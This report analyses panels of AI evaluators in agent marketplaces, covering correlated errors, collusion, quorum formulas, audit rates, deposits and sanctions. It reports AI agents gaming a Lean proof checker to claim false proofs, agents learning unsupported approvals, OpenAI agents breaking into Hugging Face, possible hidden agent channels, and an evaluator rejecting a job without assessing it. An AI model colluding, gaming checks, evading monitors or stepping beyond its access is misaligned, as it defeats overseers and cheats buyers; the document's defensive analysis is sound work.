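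The effective number of votes also does not show how often all the evaluators on a panel are wrong together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. Suppose two panels each have nine evaluators, every evaluator is wrong 30% of the time, and every pair has a phi of 0.391. On the first panel, the evaluators act as a single voter on 39.1% of items and vote independently on the rest, so all nine are wrong on 11.7% of items. On the second, items vary smoothly from easy to hard, following a beta distribution, and all nine are wrong on about 4%. Both panels have 2.18 effective votes, but a buyer who relies on unanimous approval is much safer with the second.

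### Average judges and best judges

Kohli's results seem to contradict an earlier study that made panels popular. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. But a panel can beat a large model outside it and still be no better than its own best member. Kohli says the earlier study compared its panel with the average judge, and Kohli's own panel also did well on that measure. In the main test, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, while its nine judges averaged 67.5%.

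An operator that doesn't know which judge is best does better with a panel than with a judge picked at random. Finding the best judge requires a set of items with known answers, and the best judge may differ from one kind of work to another. If the operator has already found a clearly superior judge, using a panel may reduce accuracy because weaker judges can outvote it.

If three copies of a model always give the same answer, and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Replacing two of the copies with different judges that are each right only 70% of the time raises the majority's accuracy to 82.6%, provided all three judges' errors are independent. A weaker judge can therefore add more than a strong but redundant one, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasting, also reports. But if the two weaker judges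 make identical mistakes, they always outvote the better one, and accuracy falls to 70%. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which tested forecasts about new ventures, the best single model beat both a combination of the top three models and a combination of all 20.

### Settling prediction markets

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested a mixed panel on a task much closer to releasing money from escrow. A prediction market has to establish what happened before it can pay winning bets. Kota gave three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the same search results and asked them to settle 1,189 questions with known outcomes.

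The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, a majority vote 82.9%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence 83.4%. The weighted vote therefore beat the best single model by one percentage point, or 12 questions, and Kota reports no significance test for that difference. If the models' errors had been independent, voting would have been right about 91% of the time. Their errors were correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula above, three providers supplied about 1.4 effective votes.

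Some shared mistakes came from the documents. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten search results listed him as a host, and all three models answered no. He did host, but choosing different providers would not have given the models that information.

The models' unanimous votes were right 88.3% of the time, compared with only 57.8% for split votes, so an operator could pay out on unanimous votes and send split ones for further checks. Three copies of one model would probably split less often, giving the operator fewer warnings of possible errors.

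Kota also tried letting the models read one another's reasoning before a final vote, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Of 3,567 individual answers, the models changed only 88 after reading the others' arguments, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Accuracy was already low before the debate began. When all three models agreed in the first round, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 88% for unanimous votes in the other design. These figures don't support the thesis's explanation that confident but wrong models talked others out of correct answers. Most of the loss must have another cause, perhaps a difference in the prompts.

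Evidence also suggests that discussion helps mixed groups. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes a test with groups of three forecasters, either three copies of one model or one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised its own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that this kind of deliberation improved accuracy in mixed groups but not in groups of copies. These groups were honest, however, and discussion would also give a coalition a chance to influence the other models.

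### When evaluators follow every rule and are still wrong

The case for mixing providers is stronger as protection against one provider's failures. Suppose a faulty update makes every evaluator that runs one company's model approve a certain kind of bad program. On that work, those evaluators vote exactly like colluders, so the earlier figures for a panel of nine apply. At the 30% error rate, the bad work always passes if they hold five seats, but only 19% of the time if they hold one. Limiting each provider's seats therefore helps even if ordinary errors remain as correlated as before. Mixing providers also reduces favouritism. Verga and colleagues report that their mixed panel showed less intra-model bias, the tendency of a judge to favour output from its own model.

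He and Yu study the general form of this failure, which they call the Honest Quorum Problem. In their example, an operator proposes to let a software account change a live system that it could previously only read. Several AI validators examine the same request and the same evidence. Each proves its identity, answers on time and casts only one vote, so all of them are honest in the network engineer's sense of following the voting protocol. Yet together they approve the change, which breaks a security boundary that the system was supposed to preserve.

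Conventional protocols for this kind of vote assume that only a limited number of participants misbehave and that the rest check proposals correctly. He and Yu drop the second assumption and count three quantities separately:

- f is the largest number of validators that may collude or break the rules.
- e is the largest number of rule-following validators likely to approve the same bad proposal.
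- u is the largest number of rule-following validators likely to give no usable approval to a good proposal.

With N validators, the number of approvals required, q, must satisfy

f + e < q ≤ N − f − u

The left side keeps bad proposals from passing. The right side ensures that good ones can pass even if the colluders refuse to vote for them. (A shared ledger also needs q to exceed (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting results cannot both win.)

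In an invented example with seven validators and one possible colluder, He and Yu suppose that clones of one model have e = 5 and u = 2. The threshold must then be seven approvals to block bad proposals, but good proposals are guaranteed only four, so no threshold works. For validators drawn from three model families, they suppose that e = 2 and u = 1, and a threshold of five satisfies all the conditions. He and Yu have no measurements showing that real mixed panels achieve these figures. They insist that an operator must measure e and u and give a panel no credit for variety alone.

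They also prove that adding clones can reduce the risk of approving bad work only so far. If one model's evaluators can fill the quorum alone, that risk is at least the chance that the model makes them all fail together, no matter how many clones there are.

### Does diversity stop deliberate collusion?

In He and Yu's formula, mixing providers can lower e and u but does not change f, which counts colluders whatever model they run. The two conditions can both be met only if N is greater than 2f + e + u. Each colluder counts as much as two honest failures because it can both approve bad work and refuse good work. A panel of nine with four colluders therefore meets this requirement only if the honest evaluators make no mistakes of either kind.

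Ruan and Zhang, whose design makes owners liable for their agents, calculated how correlation affects the chance of catching a manipulated result. They assume three checkers, each with a probability p of 50% of noticing the manipulation if honest. With probability ρ, the honest checkers all react as one, and otherwise they react independently. The chance that at least one of m honest checkers notices is

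1 − [ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)(1 − p)^m]

| Correlation (ρ) | No colluders | One colluder | Two colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 83.8% | 72.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 76.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Ruan and Zhang set the last column to zero because two colluders out of three control the vote, and greater variety among honest checkers cannot change that. The other columns overstate how often a real vote would catch a manipulation, because they count it as caught if a single honest checker objects. If rejection takes two votes out of three and one checker colludes, both honest checkers have to notice. When each has a 50% chance of noticing, independent checkers both notice only 25% of the time, while identical ones both notice 50% of the time.

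Under majority voting, variety among honest evaluators can help colluders. On the earlier panel of nine, where honest evaluators err independently 30% of the time, three colluders raised the approval rate for bad work from 9.9% to 58%. If the honest evaluators all make the same errors, the rate stays at 30% with up to four colluders.

Identical evaluators are either all wrong or all right, and when they are right they outvote up to four colluders. With independent evaluators, a few are wrong on almost every vote, and the colluders need only a few extra votes to win. A stricter quorum reverses the result. If approval requires seven votes, three colluders succeed only 7% of the time against independent evaluators but 30% of the time against identical ones. An operator that mixes providers to resist collusion should therefore also raise the quorum, although three colluders can then block good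 work.

These calculations assume that a coalition already exists. Whether a mixed pool makes a coalition less likely to form depends on how the coalition forms. An owner with many accounts can run them on several providers' models and tell them all how to vote. The conditional bribe that Buterin described works on anyone who wants the money, whichever model they use. Evaluators also do not need to think alike to agree to approve every even-numbered item.

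Mixing providers is more likely to disrupt tacit collusion. Two copies of one model may predict each other's behaviour, which should be harder for two different models. Soffer and colleagues found that models gave in to a wrong majority less than half as often when it belonged to another group, which is consistent with this. But the groups in that test could differ only by colour label, and the models were answering questions rather than trading approvals.

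Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment on unsupported approvals gives less reason for optimism. Its published rates are for pairs of agents running the same model, so they don't show what a mixed pair would do. But models from several companies separately learned the habit of giving such approvals because the feedback rewarded it. A Gemini agent and a Claude agent might both do so, one by negotiating and the other silently. Luo and colleagues ran the closest test of a mixed pair. They paired a trained agent with an untrained copy of the same base model, and the trained agent mostly refused to go along but did not change its partner's habit. One refusal is enough to protect a panel that requires unanimity, but under majority voting the agents that refuse would have to outnumber the others.

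Provider quotas can even let a coalition win seats with fewer accounts. Suppose 90 honest evaluators include 50 running model A, 30 running B and 10 running C, and an owner registers five more accounts that run C. If each panel of nine is drawn at random from all 95 evaluators, the owner gets about half a seat per panel on average. If the rules reserve three seats for each model, the owner has five of the 15 evaluators eligible for C's seats and gets one seat on average. The quota limits accounts on C to three seats, but the owner can register others on A and B.

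### Proving which model cast a vote

A rule that evaluators must come from different providers only works if the operator knows which model each evaluator runs. In an open market, the operator often has to rely on what the evaluator's owner reports. A digital signature proves which account sent a vote, but not which model produced it. An owner who is paid to run an expensive model can save money by substituting a cheaper one. If each provider gets one seat, an owner can claim several seats by running one model and reporting it as models from different providers.

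He and Yu propose that every vote carry a record of the model version, prompt, tools and evidence behind it. For an open model, the record can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and for a closed one, the provider's published version label. But an owner could copy either into the record without using the model. He and Yu therefore add continuous testing to show when a model's behaviour changes. They would also make a panel's approval expire, typically after 30 days, and revoke it whenever a model or tool changes. These measures matter even when owners are honest, because a provider can update a model without telling anyone, and two models that used to fail separately may begin to fail together.

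Test items would expose an owner who substituted a very different model, but a close relative of the claimed model might pass. An owner who recognised the tests could also send them to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ruan and Zhang note that inspecting another owner's software would require trusted hardware that can attest to the code it runs. An operator can avoid the problem by calling every model itself, but then it controls the whole panel, and buyers have to trust the operator instead of the evaluators' owners.

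Verifying which model cast a vote doesn't prove that the vote was honest, because a genuine Claude or Gemini model can follow a prompt that tells it to approve one seller's work. The operator also has to verify the instructions and the evidence, since colluding evaluators can run on a variety of models.

Different brands may also share one underlying model. If five of nine evaluation services resell the same model with the same settings, and its answers do not vary, that model decides every majority vote and the panel is exactly as accurate as that model alone. Reselling a model under another name is easy to prohibit, but violations are hard to detect. Partial overlap is even harder to detect, because models that started from the same open weights, or were trained on another model's answers, may have different names, prices and owners. He and Yu observe that operators usually cannot inspect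 the training data or ancestry of closed models. They recommend setting thresholds as if some hidden correlation exists, even when tests have not found it.

### Cost and the supply of capable judges

A mixed panel need not be expensive. Verga and colleagues' panel cost less than one large judge because its members were small, and Kohli's results suggest stopping at about five members. But the cheapest way to add variety is to include weaker models, which may be wrong more often or fail to give a usable verdict. In Sun and colleagues' test, GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on a third of the answers. According to He and Yu, a varied panel can also be slower and more complex to run, and may expose private data to more companies. Legal restrictions on where data may go can also exclude otherwise suitable models.

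Fewer providers have models that can evaluate difficult work. Suppose only four companies have models that can judge a complex security program, errors from different companies' models have a pairwise phi correlation of 0.39, and copies of the same model make identical mistakes. A panel with equal numbers of all four models is equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.39), or about 1.8, independent votes, whether it has four members or forty. The operator could add weaker models for variety, but they may do no better than chance on this work.

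## Checking results outside the voting platform

An operator with no reliable evaluators left can still check the work directly. Off-platform verification uses evidence that doesn't come from the vote. For example, the operator can run a program that nine evaluators approved. If the program garbles customer records, the approval was wrong, whether a seller bribed the evaluators or they all missed the same bug.

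In the earlier example where all nine evaluators approved two items in every hundred regardless of quality, a 9–0 approval was right only about 75% of the time. If the operator also runs a test that fails 90% of bad programs and 5% of good ones, about 97% of the programs that get a 9–0 approval and pass the test are good.

The improvement depends on the test catching bugs that the panel misses. If the same AI model writes the test and judges the program, it may fail to test for the bug it misses when judging, in which case the figure stays near 75%.

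### What each kind of evidence establishes

The verifier in the AI doctor study had the correct answers, but operators usually have to make do with weaker evidence.

Running a program shows whether it works on particular inputs. A buyer could give the customer-records program a sample of messy records and compare the output with a version that staff cleaned by hand. The run takes almost no effort, but people have to spend time preparing the sample, and the program may still fail on other records. Whoever writes the tests or controls the machine can corrupt the check. A seller who learns the tests in advance can also write a program that does little more than pass them.

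Some networks repeat an evaluator's computation to check that it ran the required model. In *EigenAI* (2026), a client can ask a small random group of nodes to repeat a computation as a light audit that carries no penalty. A formal challenge goes to a committee drawn in proportion to stake, which needs a large majority, such as two-thirds, to settle it. Committee members compare outputs byte by byte, so honest members have little room to disagree. A match confirms that the model produced the verdict but doesn't show that the verdict is correct, because a model with a blind spot will make the same mistake when the computation is repeated.

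The committee also decides by vote, so a coalition could capture its decision. *VeriLLM* (2025) rewards verifiers that agree with the main cluster of results and penalises the others. Its proof that the first check is usually right holds only if the share of honest verifiers exceeds 1/[2(1 − μ)²], where μ is the chance that an honest result falls outside the permitted tolerance. If μ is 10%, at least 62% of verifiers must be honest.

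Expert reviewers can judge qualities that no test covers, such as whether a program will be safe to maintain, but they are expensive. If a review costs $200, reviewing 10% of jobs adds $20 to the average job. Reviewers also depend on whoever supplies the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, and METR (2026) acknowledges that they delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI had redacted some figures.

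Reviewers can take bribes too. In *TRUST* (2026), a proposed network for auditing AI systems, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct verdict and may lose 8 for a wrong one. If half of wrong verdicts are penalized, an honest auditor who is right 70% of the time earns an average of 3 units per verdict, while one who always gives the wrong verdict loses an average of 4. A bribe of more than 7 units per verdict would make lying more profitable than honesty, even if the verdict released a far larger payment. *TRUST* (2025) describes penalties that fall less often on auditors with good reputations. This protects careful auditors from bad luck, but it also means the most trusted auditor risks the least by selling a single verdict.

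People who use the work may discover faults that every reviewer missed. A buyer whose invoices start going to the wrong addresses has good evidence that the program is bad, and the operator can easily collect that evidence. But it may arrive after the payment is final. Buyers who want a refund also have a reason to exaggerate, and a seller can invent satisfied customers, as the operator of the 30 fake buyers on Agoragentic did.

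Ownership records show who controls an evaluator but not how good its work is. If they show that one person owns all nine evaluators, the buyer has one opinion instead of nine, although that opinion may be correct. Checking identities costs money and reduces owners' privacy. An owner can get around the check by paying other people to register accounts or by bribing whoever keeps the register. Even accurate records would not reveal that nine separate owners had agreed on a verdict in advance.

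### The audit rate that deters cheating

An operator that can't check everything can audit a random sample. If it draws the sample from real jobs after the votes are final, evaluators can't tell in advance which verdicts it will check. Planted questions don't have this advantage. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that workers flag them when the operator repeats a small pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) warns that planted questions can be vulnerable to collusion.

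The audit rate needed to deter cheating depends on what an evaluator can gain and lose. Suppose it gains g from a false approval that escapes an audit, and loses L if an audit exposes it. With an audit rate of a, its average profit is

(1 − a)g − aL

Cheating stops being profitable when the audit rate a exceeds g/(g + L), where g is the evaluator's gain from cheating and L is its penalty if an audit exposes it. If g is $10 and L is $90, the operator must audit more than 10% of approvals. This assumes that an exposed evaluator also forfeits the $10. If the $10 is a bribe the evaluator can keep, the rate must exceed g/L, or about 11%.

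A lower audit rate may catch a cheat without deterring it. At 5%, audits have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of catching at least one of twenty false approvals. Yet the evaluator makes an average profit of $5 on each false approval, or $100 on all twenty. If the operator expels it the first time an audit catches it, its average total profit falls to about $64, so cheating is still profitable unless expulsion also costs the evaluator more than $64 in honest income.

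The operator can usually take no more than the evaluator has deposited. When the deposit is small compared with the gain, random audits become impractical:

| Gain from a false approval | Deposit at risk | Audit rate must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | 10% |
| $100 | $90 | 53% |
| $1,000 | $90 | 92% |
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 10% |

An operator can ask for larger deposits on valuable jobs or audit those jobs more often. It can also hold the payment until the audit is over, but this only removes gains that come through the market, not bribes paid elsewhere.

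These rates assume that every audit is correct. That is nearly true in *TAO* (2025), which checks neural-network computations through random audits and voluntary challenges. There, a combined checking rate of 5% gives a 4.995% chance of catching a cheat. Human reviewers of software would miss much more. If they overlook 30% of false approvals, the 10% rate in the first row would have to rise to about 14% to compensate.

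Larger penalties allow fewer audits but also cost honest evaluators more. If half of all work is bad and an honest evaluator wrongly approves 30% of it, 15% of its verdicts are false approvals. With a 10% audit rate and a $90 penalty for each false approval caught, it loses an average of $1.35 per job, so the job must pay more than that. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) explores this trade-off in a simulation of 600 rounds of voting. When the penalty multiplier was 1.5, auditors who were right only 65% of the time could still make money. The study recommends a multiplier of 2, because harsher penalties might drive honest auditors away from difficult cases. However, it penalizes auditors for disagreeing with the committee, so honest auditors would be penalized if the committee reached a false majority.

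#### Deposits that shrink

Taking only part of a deposit creates another problem when the same evaluator can cheat many times. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses companies that deposit money, promise to run a particular AI model, and can save money by secretly running a cheaper one.

Suppose a company deposits $1,000 and saves $20 each time it cheats. The network audits 10% of its work and takes 20% of the remaining deposit whenever it finds cheating. At first, the average loss each time the company cheats is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $20, the same amount it saves. After one penalty, the deposit is $800 and the average loss falls to $16, so cheating becomes profitable, and more so with each further penalty.

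Shang and colleagues calculate that the deposit must instead be large enough to satisfy

caS ≥ Δ[1 + δca/(1 − δ)]

Here c is the audit rate, a is the share of the deposit that the network takes, S is the initial deposit, and Δ is the gain from cheating. The discount factor δ measures how much the company values the next day's business, which it discounts mainly because it may have left the network by then. The company in the example would need a deposit of $1,380 with δ at 0.95 and $1,980 with δ at 0.98.

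Shang and colleagues applied their model to three networks, including EigenAI and VeriLLM. All three passed the simple one-time test, but a company that kept cheating could earn 1.5% to about 8% more than an honest one. Taking the whole deposit after the first offence removes this advantage, and making the company refill its deposit before it works again should too. The model covers a single company facing an honest auditor, but an evaluator in a coalition might have accomplices among the auditors.

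### Paying evaluators with a few trusted answers

Audits can reward careful work as well as punish false approvals. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied how many trusted answers such audits need. Their main example is a class where students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants regrade a few.

They first prove that comparing students' grades with one another isn't enough. For any payment scheme that uses only the grades and no prior knowledge of how honest grades are related, there are situations in which everyone earns more by basing grades on something obvious, such as an essay's length, than by working honestly. The coalition that approved even-numbered items exploited the same weakness.

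Their alternative compares an evaluator's verdict with a trusted answer some of the time and pays a flat amount otherwise. On a checked item, the evaluator earns 1 if its verdict matches the trusted answer, and loses 1 if its verdict on another item matches the trusted answer to an unrelated item. If half of all items are good, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per checked item on average. An evaluator that approves only even-numbered items earns nothing on average.

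Careful work is worthwhile when the checking rate p exceeds

p = C / (H − N)

C is the cost of doing the work properly, H is the average reward for honest work on a checked item, and N is the best average reward available without effort. If reading an item costs 0.03 and H − N is 0.3, the operator has to check 0.03/0.3, or 10%, of items. Other evaluators' votes don't affect the payment, so joining a coalition doesn't raise it.

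It might seem better to replace the flat payment with peer prediction, so that unchecked items also encourage honesty. Gao and colleagues prove that this does not reduce the number of checks for any of the general-purpose schemes they examined. In the earlier example, peer prediction paid honest evaluators 0.18 per item and the even-number coalition 0.50. Honest work pays better than joining the coalition only when

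0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − p)

This requires checking more than 56% of items, compared with 10% under the flat payment, because the checks must outweigh what the coalition earns on unchecked items.

Gao and colleagues report that a grading system with flat payments worked well in a large class over three years. But the students were rewarded with grades, which cost the teacher nothing, and the proof doesn't account for how much the operator spends on rewards. The proof also concerns evaluators who want to avoid effort, and a seller's bribe can easily exceed a reward designed to compensate them for reading. An operator facing bribery would therefore still need penalties of the size calculated above.

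### Checking before and after the vote

An operator can test evaluators before they vote, check the result afterwards, or do both. Oikarinen and Xing (2025), in *A Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Colluding Attack Defense System*, simulated a pool of 15 agents that voted on 60 consecutive tasks. Before each task, checkers gave some of the chosen agents a question with a known answer and permanently excluded any that failed. After the vote, a checker examined one random member of the majority. If that agent turned out to be colluding, the task failed and the whole majority was excluded.

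The table shows how often tasks succeeded, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Colluders among 15 agents | Check before the vote only | Checks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 13 | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| 14 | 88.8% | 93.6% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% |

The second check helped substantially only when almost all the agents were colluding. Most tasks still succeeded with 14 colluders because the checks permanently removed colluders early on, leaving the one honest agent to decide the remaining tasks alone. When Oikarinen and Xing varied the budget for agents and checkers, one check often did as well as two.

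The simulation makes colluders unusually easy to catch. They fail the known-answer question, but a coalition that favours one seller would answer it correctly. The checkers are perfect, and honest agents are right 99.99% of the time. When Oikarinen and Xing lowered honest accuracy to 70%, tasks succeeded 79% of the time with either method. An evaluator with 70% accuracy would also fail a one-question test 30% of the time, so permanent exclusion after one wrong answer would soon empty the pool of honest members.

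In *A Q-Learning Based Multi-Agent Mechanism for Collusion Tolerance in Voting-Based Systems* (2026), the two researchers trained a program to decide how many agents and checkers to use for each task. With 50 colluders among 150 agents, tasks succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% under their earlier method. The new method used fewer resources because the program started with many checkers and used fewer once most colluders were gone. With 100 colluders, its success rate fell to 81%.

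Cutting back on checks works in this simulation because colluders lie from the start and never adapt. A real coalition could behave honestly until checks became rare, then lie. Keeping a minimum rate of random audits would make waiting less attractive, but it would also mean rechecking many honest evaluators who have already passed.

### When the checker itself has a flaw

Agents can also learn to deceive an automatic check. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could exchange messages, post on a public board and read one another's accepted proofs in a shared library. The researchers instructed them not to cheat.

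Lean checked the steps of each proof, but the system also had to make sure that the proof established the intended statement, which it did with a few light checks. After the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, one found a way to get the system to accept proofs that didn't establish the intended statements. Other agents learned the method from the library and direct messages. In about 27 minutes, they used it to claim all 34 remaining problems.

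The system locked each problem as soon as it accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to a false one. Some agents that had begun honestly started cheating after they saw false proofs succeed. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Behaviour | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then used the flaw | 5% |
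| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Did not notice | 62% |

Nobody had told the agents to police one another. One that had lost a difficult problem found the cheating method in the library, warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working. Another confirmed that the system accepted false proofs, then reported the flaw. Several agents suggested a sound fix, which was to compare the statement each proof established with the intended one. The cheating continued because nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in, and the agents could not remove false proofs or reopen problems.

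The system's record listed all 71 problems as solved. If a mathematician had properly examined five accepted proofs chosen at random, they would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one false proof. Automatic checks and random human audits therefore work well together, as long as the audit doesn't use the same software.

The experiment is evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it will. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes it as a case study that was not designed to test cheating. All the agents ran the same model, so the proportions might be quite different with another model. According to The Indian Express's *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the researchers recommend giving agents communication channels that people can monitor, because agents without them may set up hidden ones.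 They also suggest penalties that increase with repeated offences.

The whistleblowers were useful because anyone could verify their claim by submitting a false proof and watching the system accept it. The operator would have learned less by polling the agents, since most of them hadn't noticed anything wrong. Likewise, an evaluator that reports a fault in a program could include an input that makes the program fail. The buyer could then check a lone dissenting vote without trusting the evaluator that cast it.

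### Work with no checkable answer

Many jobs have no test that settles whether the work is good. A buyer can test a program by running it, but a good marketing plan may fail because a competitor cuts prices, and a bad one may succeed. An expert's opinion usually takes the place of a correct answer. Gao and colleagues' method allows for experts who make mistakes, as long as they are not biased, but it needs more checks when the experts are less reliable. The table continues the example in which evaluators are right 80% of the time and reading an item costs 0.03.

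| How often the expert is right | Share of items the expert must check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 55% | 100% |

Larger rewards would bring these shares down. But an operator can't measure how often an expert is right about marketing plans without correct answers to compare against. It can measure whether two experts agree, but experts who learned from the same sources can agree because they share the same mistakes.

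Parts of such work can often be checked. Someone can confirm that the plan's market figures match their sources, that its budget adds up, and that the customers it quotes exist. A plan that fails these checks is probably bad, and evaluators who approved it without comment were careless or dishonest. But a poor plan can still pass, and colluding evaluators could base their false approvals on qualities nobody can verify.

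A company logo or a short story may have no correct verdict, only the honest reactions of different judges. A coalition can still cheat a buyer who paid for nine separate opinions by agreeing on a verdict in advance. Examining the logo won't reveal the collusion, so the buyer would need evidence of how the votes came about, such as ownership records, payments from the designer, or an account from a member of the coalition.

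## Deciding that evaluators colluded and acting on it

Suppose a market's monthly analysis of 200 evaluators flags four whose errors overlap far more than usual. Most of the shared errors are approvals of one seller's programs. The four may be colluding, or they may all run the same model, which misreads that seller's code. The market's operator has to decide what to do about the four evaluators, and about the buyers who paid for the programs, before it knows which explanation is correct.

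### How much proof each step needs

The operator has options between ignoring a flag and confiscating deposits. Idowu and colleagues recommend responses that become more severe as confidence in collusion grows. A weak flag leads to closer scrutiny, moderate evidence to an audit and restricted communication, and only strong evidence to sanctions.

One way to set the thresholds is to compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose a step prevents harm B if an evaluator is colluding and causes harm C if it is honest. The step is worthwhile when the probability of collusion exceeds C/(B + C). The table uses invented figures for one evaluator.

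| Step | Saved if it is colluding (B) | Cost if it is honest (C) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review of its approvals | $3,800 | $200 | 5% |
| One month's suspension | $4,000 | $1,000 | 20% |
| Permanent ban and loss of deposit | $2,000 | $18,000 | 90% |

The last row assumes a $9,000 deposit and $9,000 in lost income. The ban saves relatively little because the suspension has already stopped the false approvals. An operator that also counts the deterrent effect on other evaluators would accept weaker proof, so it should set these figures before it has a suspect.

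In the earlier pool where 20 honest evaluators shared a model, only about 5% of flags were right, which would barely justify a review. Suppose the review runs fresh copies of the model the four evaluators claim to use, and the copies reject most of the programs the four approved. If that result is 20 times as likely with collusion as without it, the probability of collusion rises from 5% to 51%. Unexplained payments from the seller, if also 20 times as likely with collusion, would raise it to 95%. Multiplying the two factors this way is valid only if the two findings are independent and have no common innocent cause.

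Publishing the thresholds is fair to honest evaluators, who can then contest a mistaken flag, but it also shows a coalition how much it can collude without being flagged. Two evaluators that are otherwise independent and wrong 20% of the time could coordinate on one item in ten and still have an average phi of 0.29, so they would usually stay under a published limit of 0.3. The operator could instead publish the procedure and the standard of proof, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's cutoff, and reveal the cutoff at any hearing. The accused could then confirm that nobody had changed the cutoff to catch them. The cutoff would have to vary from month to month, or everyone would learn future cutoffs from one hearing.

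### Who sees the votes

Correlation analysis requires a record of who voted for what, but vote buyers can use the same record to check whether they got what they paid for. *Designing Infrastructure Where Exploits Destroy Themselves* describes BeTrueCore, a planned voting system meant to prevent this check with a method called MACI (Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure). Voters send encrypted votes and can replace them until a deadline, so a bribed evaluator could show the briber an approval and then secretly change it to a rejection. A coordinator counts the final votes and publishes a cryptographic proof that the count is correct.

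BeTrueCore's developers argue that a corrupt coordinator could interrupt the service but not falsify the result. In MACI, however, the coordinator can decrypt the votes, so a corrupt one could sell buyers proof of how people voted, which the system is meant to withhold. BeTrueCore's developers have not yet launched their system, and they ask whether its protection would hold against an attacker who watches every intermediate choice in real time.

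Secrecy is also harder to maintain on a small panel. A published 9–0 result reveals all nine votes. If evaluators earn a reward only for voting with the majority, the payments reveal their votes too. But a seller who promises all nine evaluators a bonus if the work passes doesn't need to see individual votes, and an owner with several accounts already knows how they voted.

Idowu and colleagues point out a similar conflict in human markets, where openness helps expose corruption but also lets colluders check on one another. Their suggestions for AI agents include delayed or aggregated results and pseudonyms that change over time. Changing pseudonyms would break up the voting records that correlation analysis needs, but an outside auditor could hold the key linking each agent's pseudonyms, run the analysis and pass only suspicious clusters to the operator. That would limit who sees the votes,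 but it would also give vote buyers good reason to bribe the auditor.

Even an operator with full access sees only the votes in its own market. If the 310 shared votes needed to detect a phi of 0.3 among 200 evaluators are spread evenly over three markets, each operator sees about 103 and none has enough. Pooling the records would solve this, but the operators would need to recognise the same evaluator under different account names, and some owners may have privacy reasons to refuse.

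### What the accused can answer

The owners of the four evaluators can defend themselves only if they know which votes aroused suspicion. One owner might show that its evaluator runs a common model, which could explain the matching votes, and the operator can test that explanation by running the same model. Another might say that someone copied its votes. Correlation doesn't show who copied whom, so an honest evaluator looks as suspicious as the one copying it. This is one form of what Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem.

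Questioning the evaluators may not reveal collusion. Idowu and colleagues argue that a model can learn a collusive habit without representing it as collusion, and such a model could not report it. An evaluator's owner could also blame the market. If the market's feedback taught evaluators to approve work without evidence, as feedback did in Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment, changing the feedback would be a better remedy than a fine.

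The market's rules also have to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation. An evaluator helps the buyer if it sends the others an input that crashes the program, but undermines the panel if it sends them its intended verdict. Because a crash report also hints at a verdict, a ban on sharing verdicts would be hard to apply. A clearer rule would allow evaluators to share evidence only with the whole panel and on a record the buyer can read. Under this rule, evaluators could still become less independent by all waiting for someone else's crash report, although nobody would be deceived.

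An automated evaluator can treat a new account as if it had a bad record. In April 2026, developers testing a market on a trial network had an evaluator called AHM judge a job, as they recount in the forum discussion of the draft standard by Crapis and colleagues. AHM rejected the job without assessing the work because the seller's account scored 58 out of 100. Most of that score came from a rating for consistent behaviour, but the developers had created the account for the test, so it had almost no behaviour to rate. They and AHM's operator agreed that a new account and one with a bad record may deserve different treatment. The developers then added a way for evaluators to declare their methods, so that buyers and sellers can find out what their evaluator judges.

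### One owner on both sides of a job

In a forum post on ERC-8183, a draft standard by Crapis and colleagues, a developer described how a seller who secretly controls the evaluator's address can deliver nothing, approve the job and collect the payment. The blockchain then shows an ordinary completed job. The standard also lets the buyer act as evaluator, so a dishonest buyer can reject good work and take the money back.

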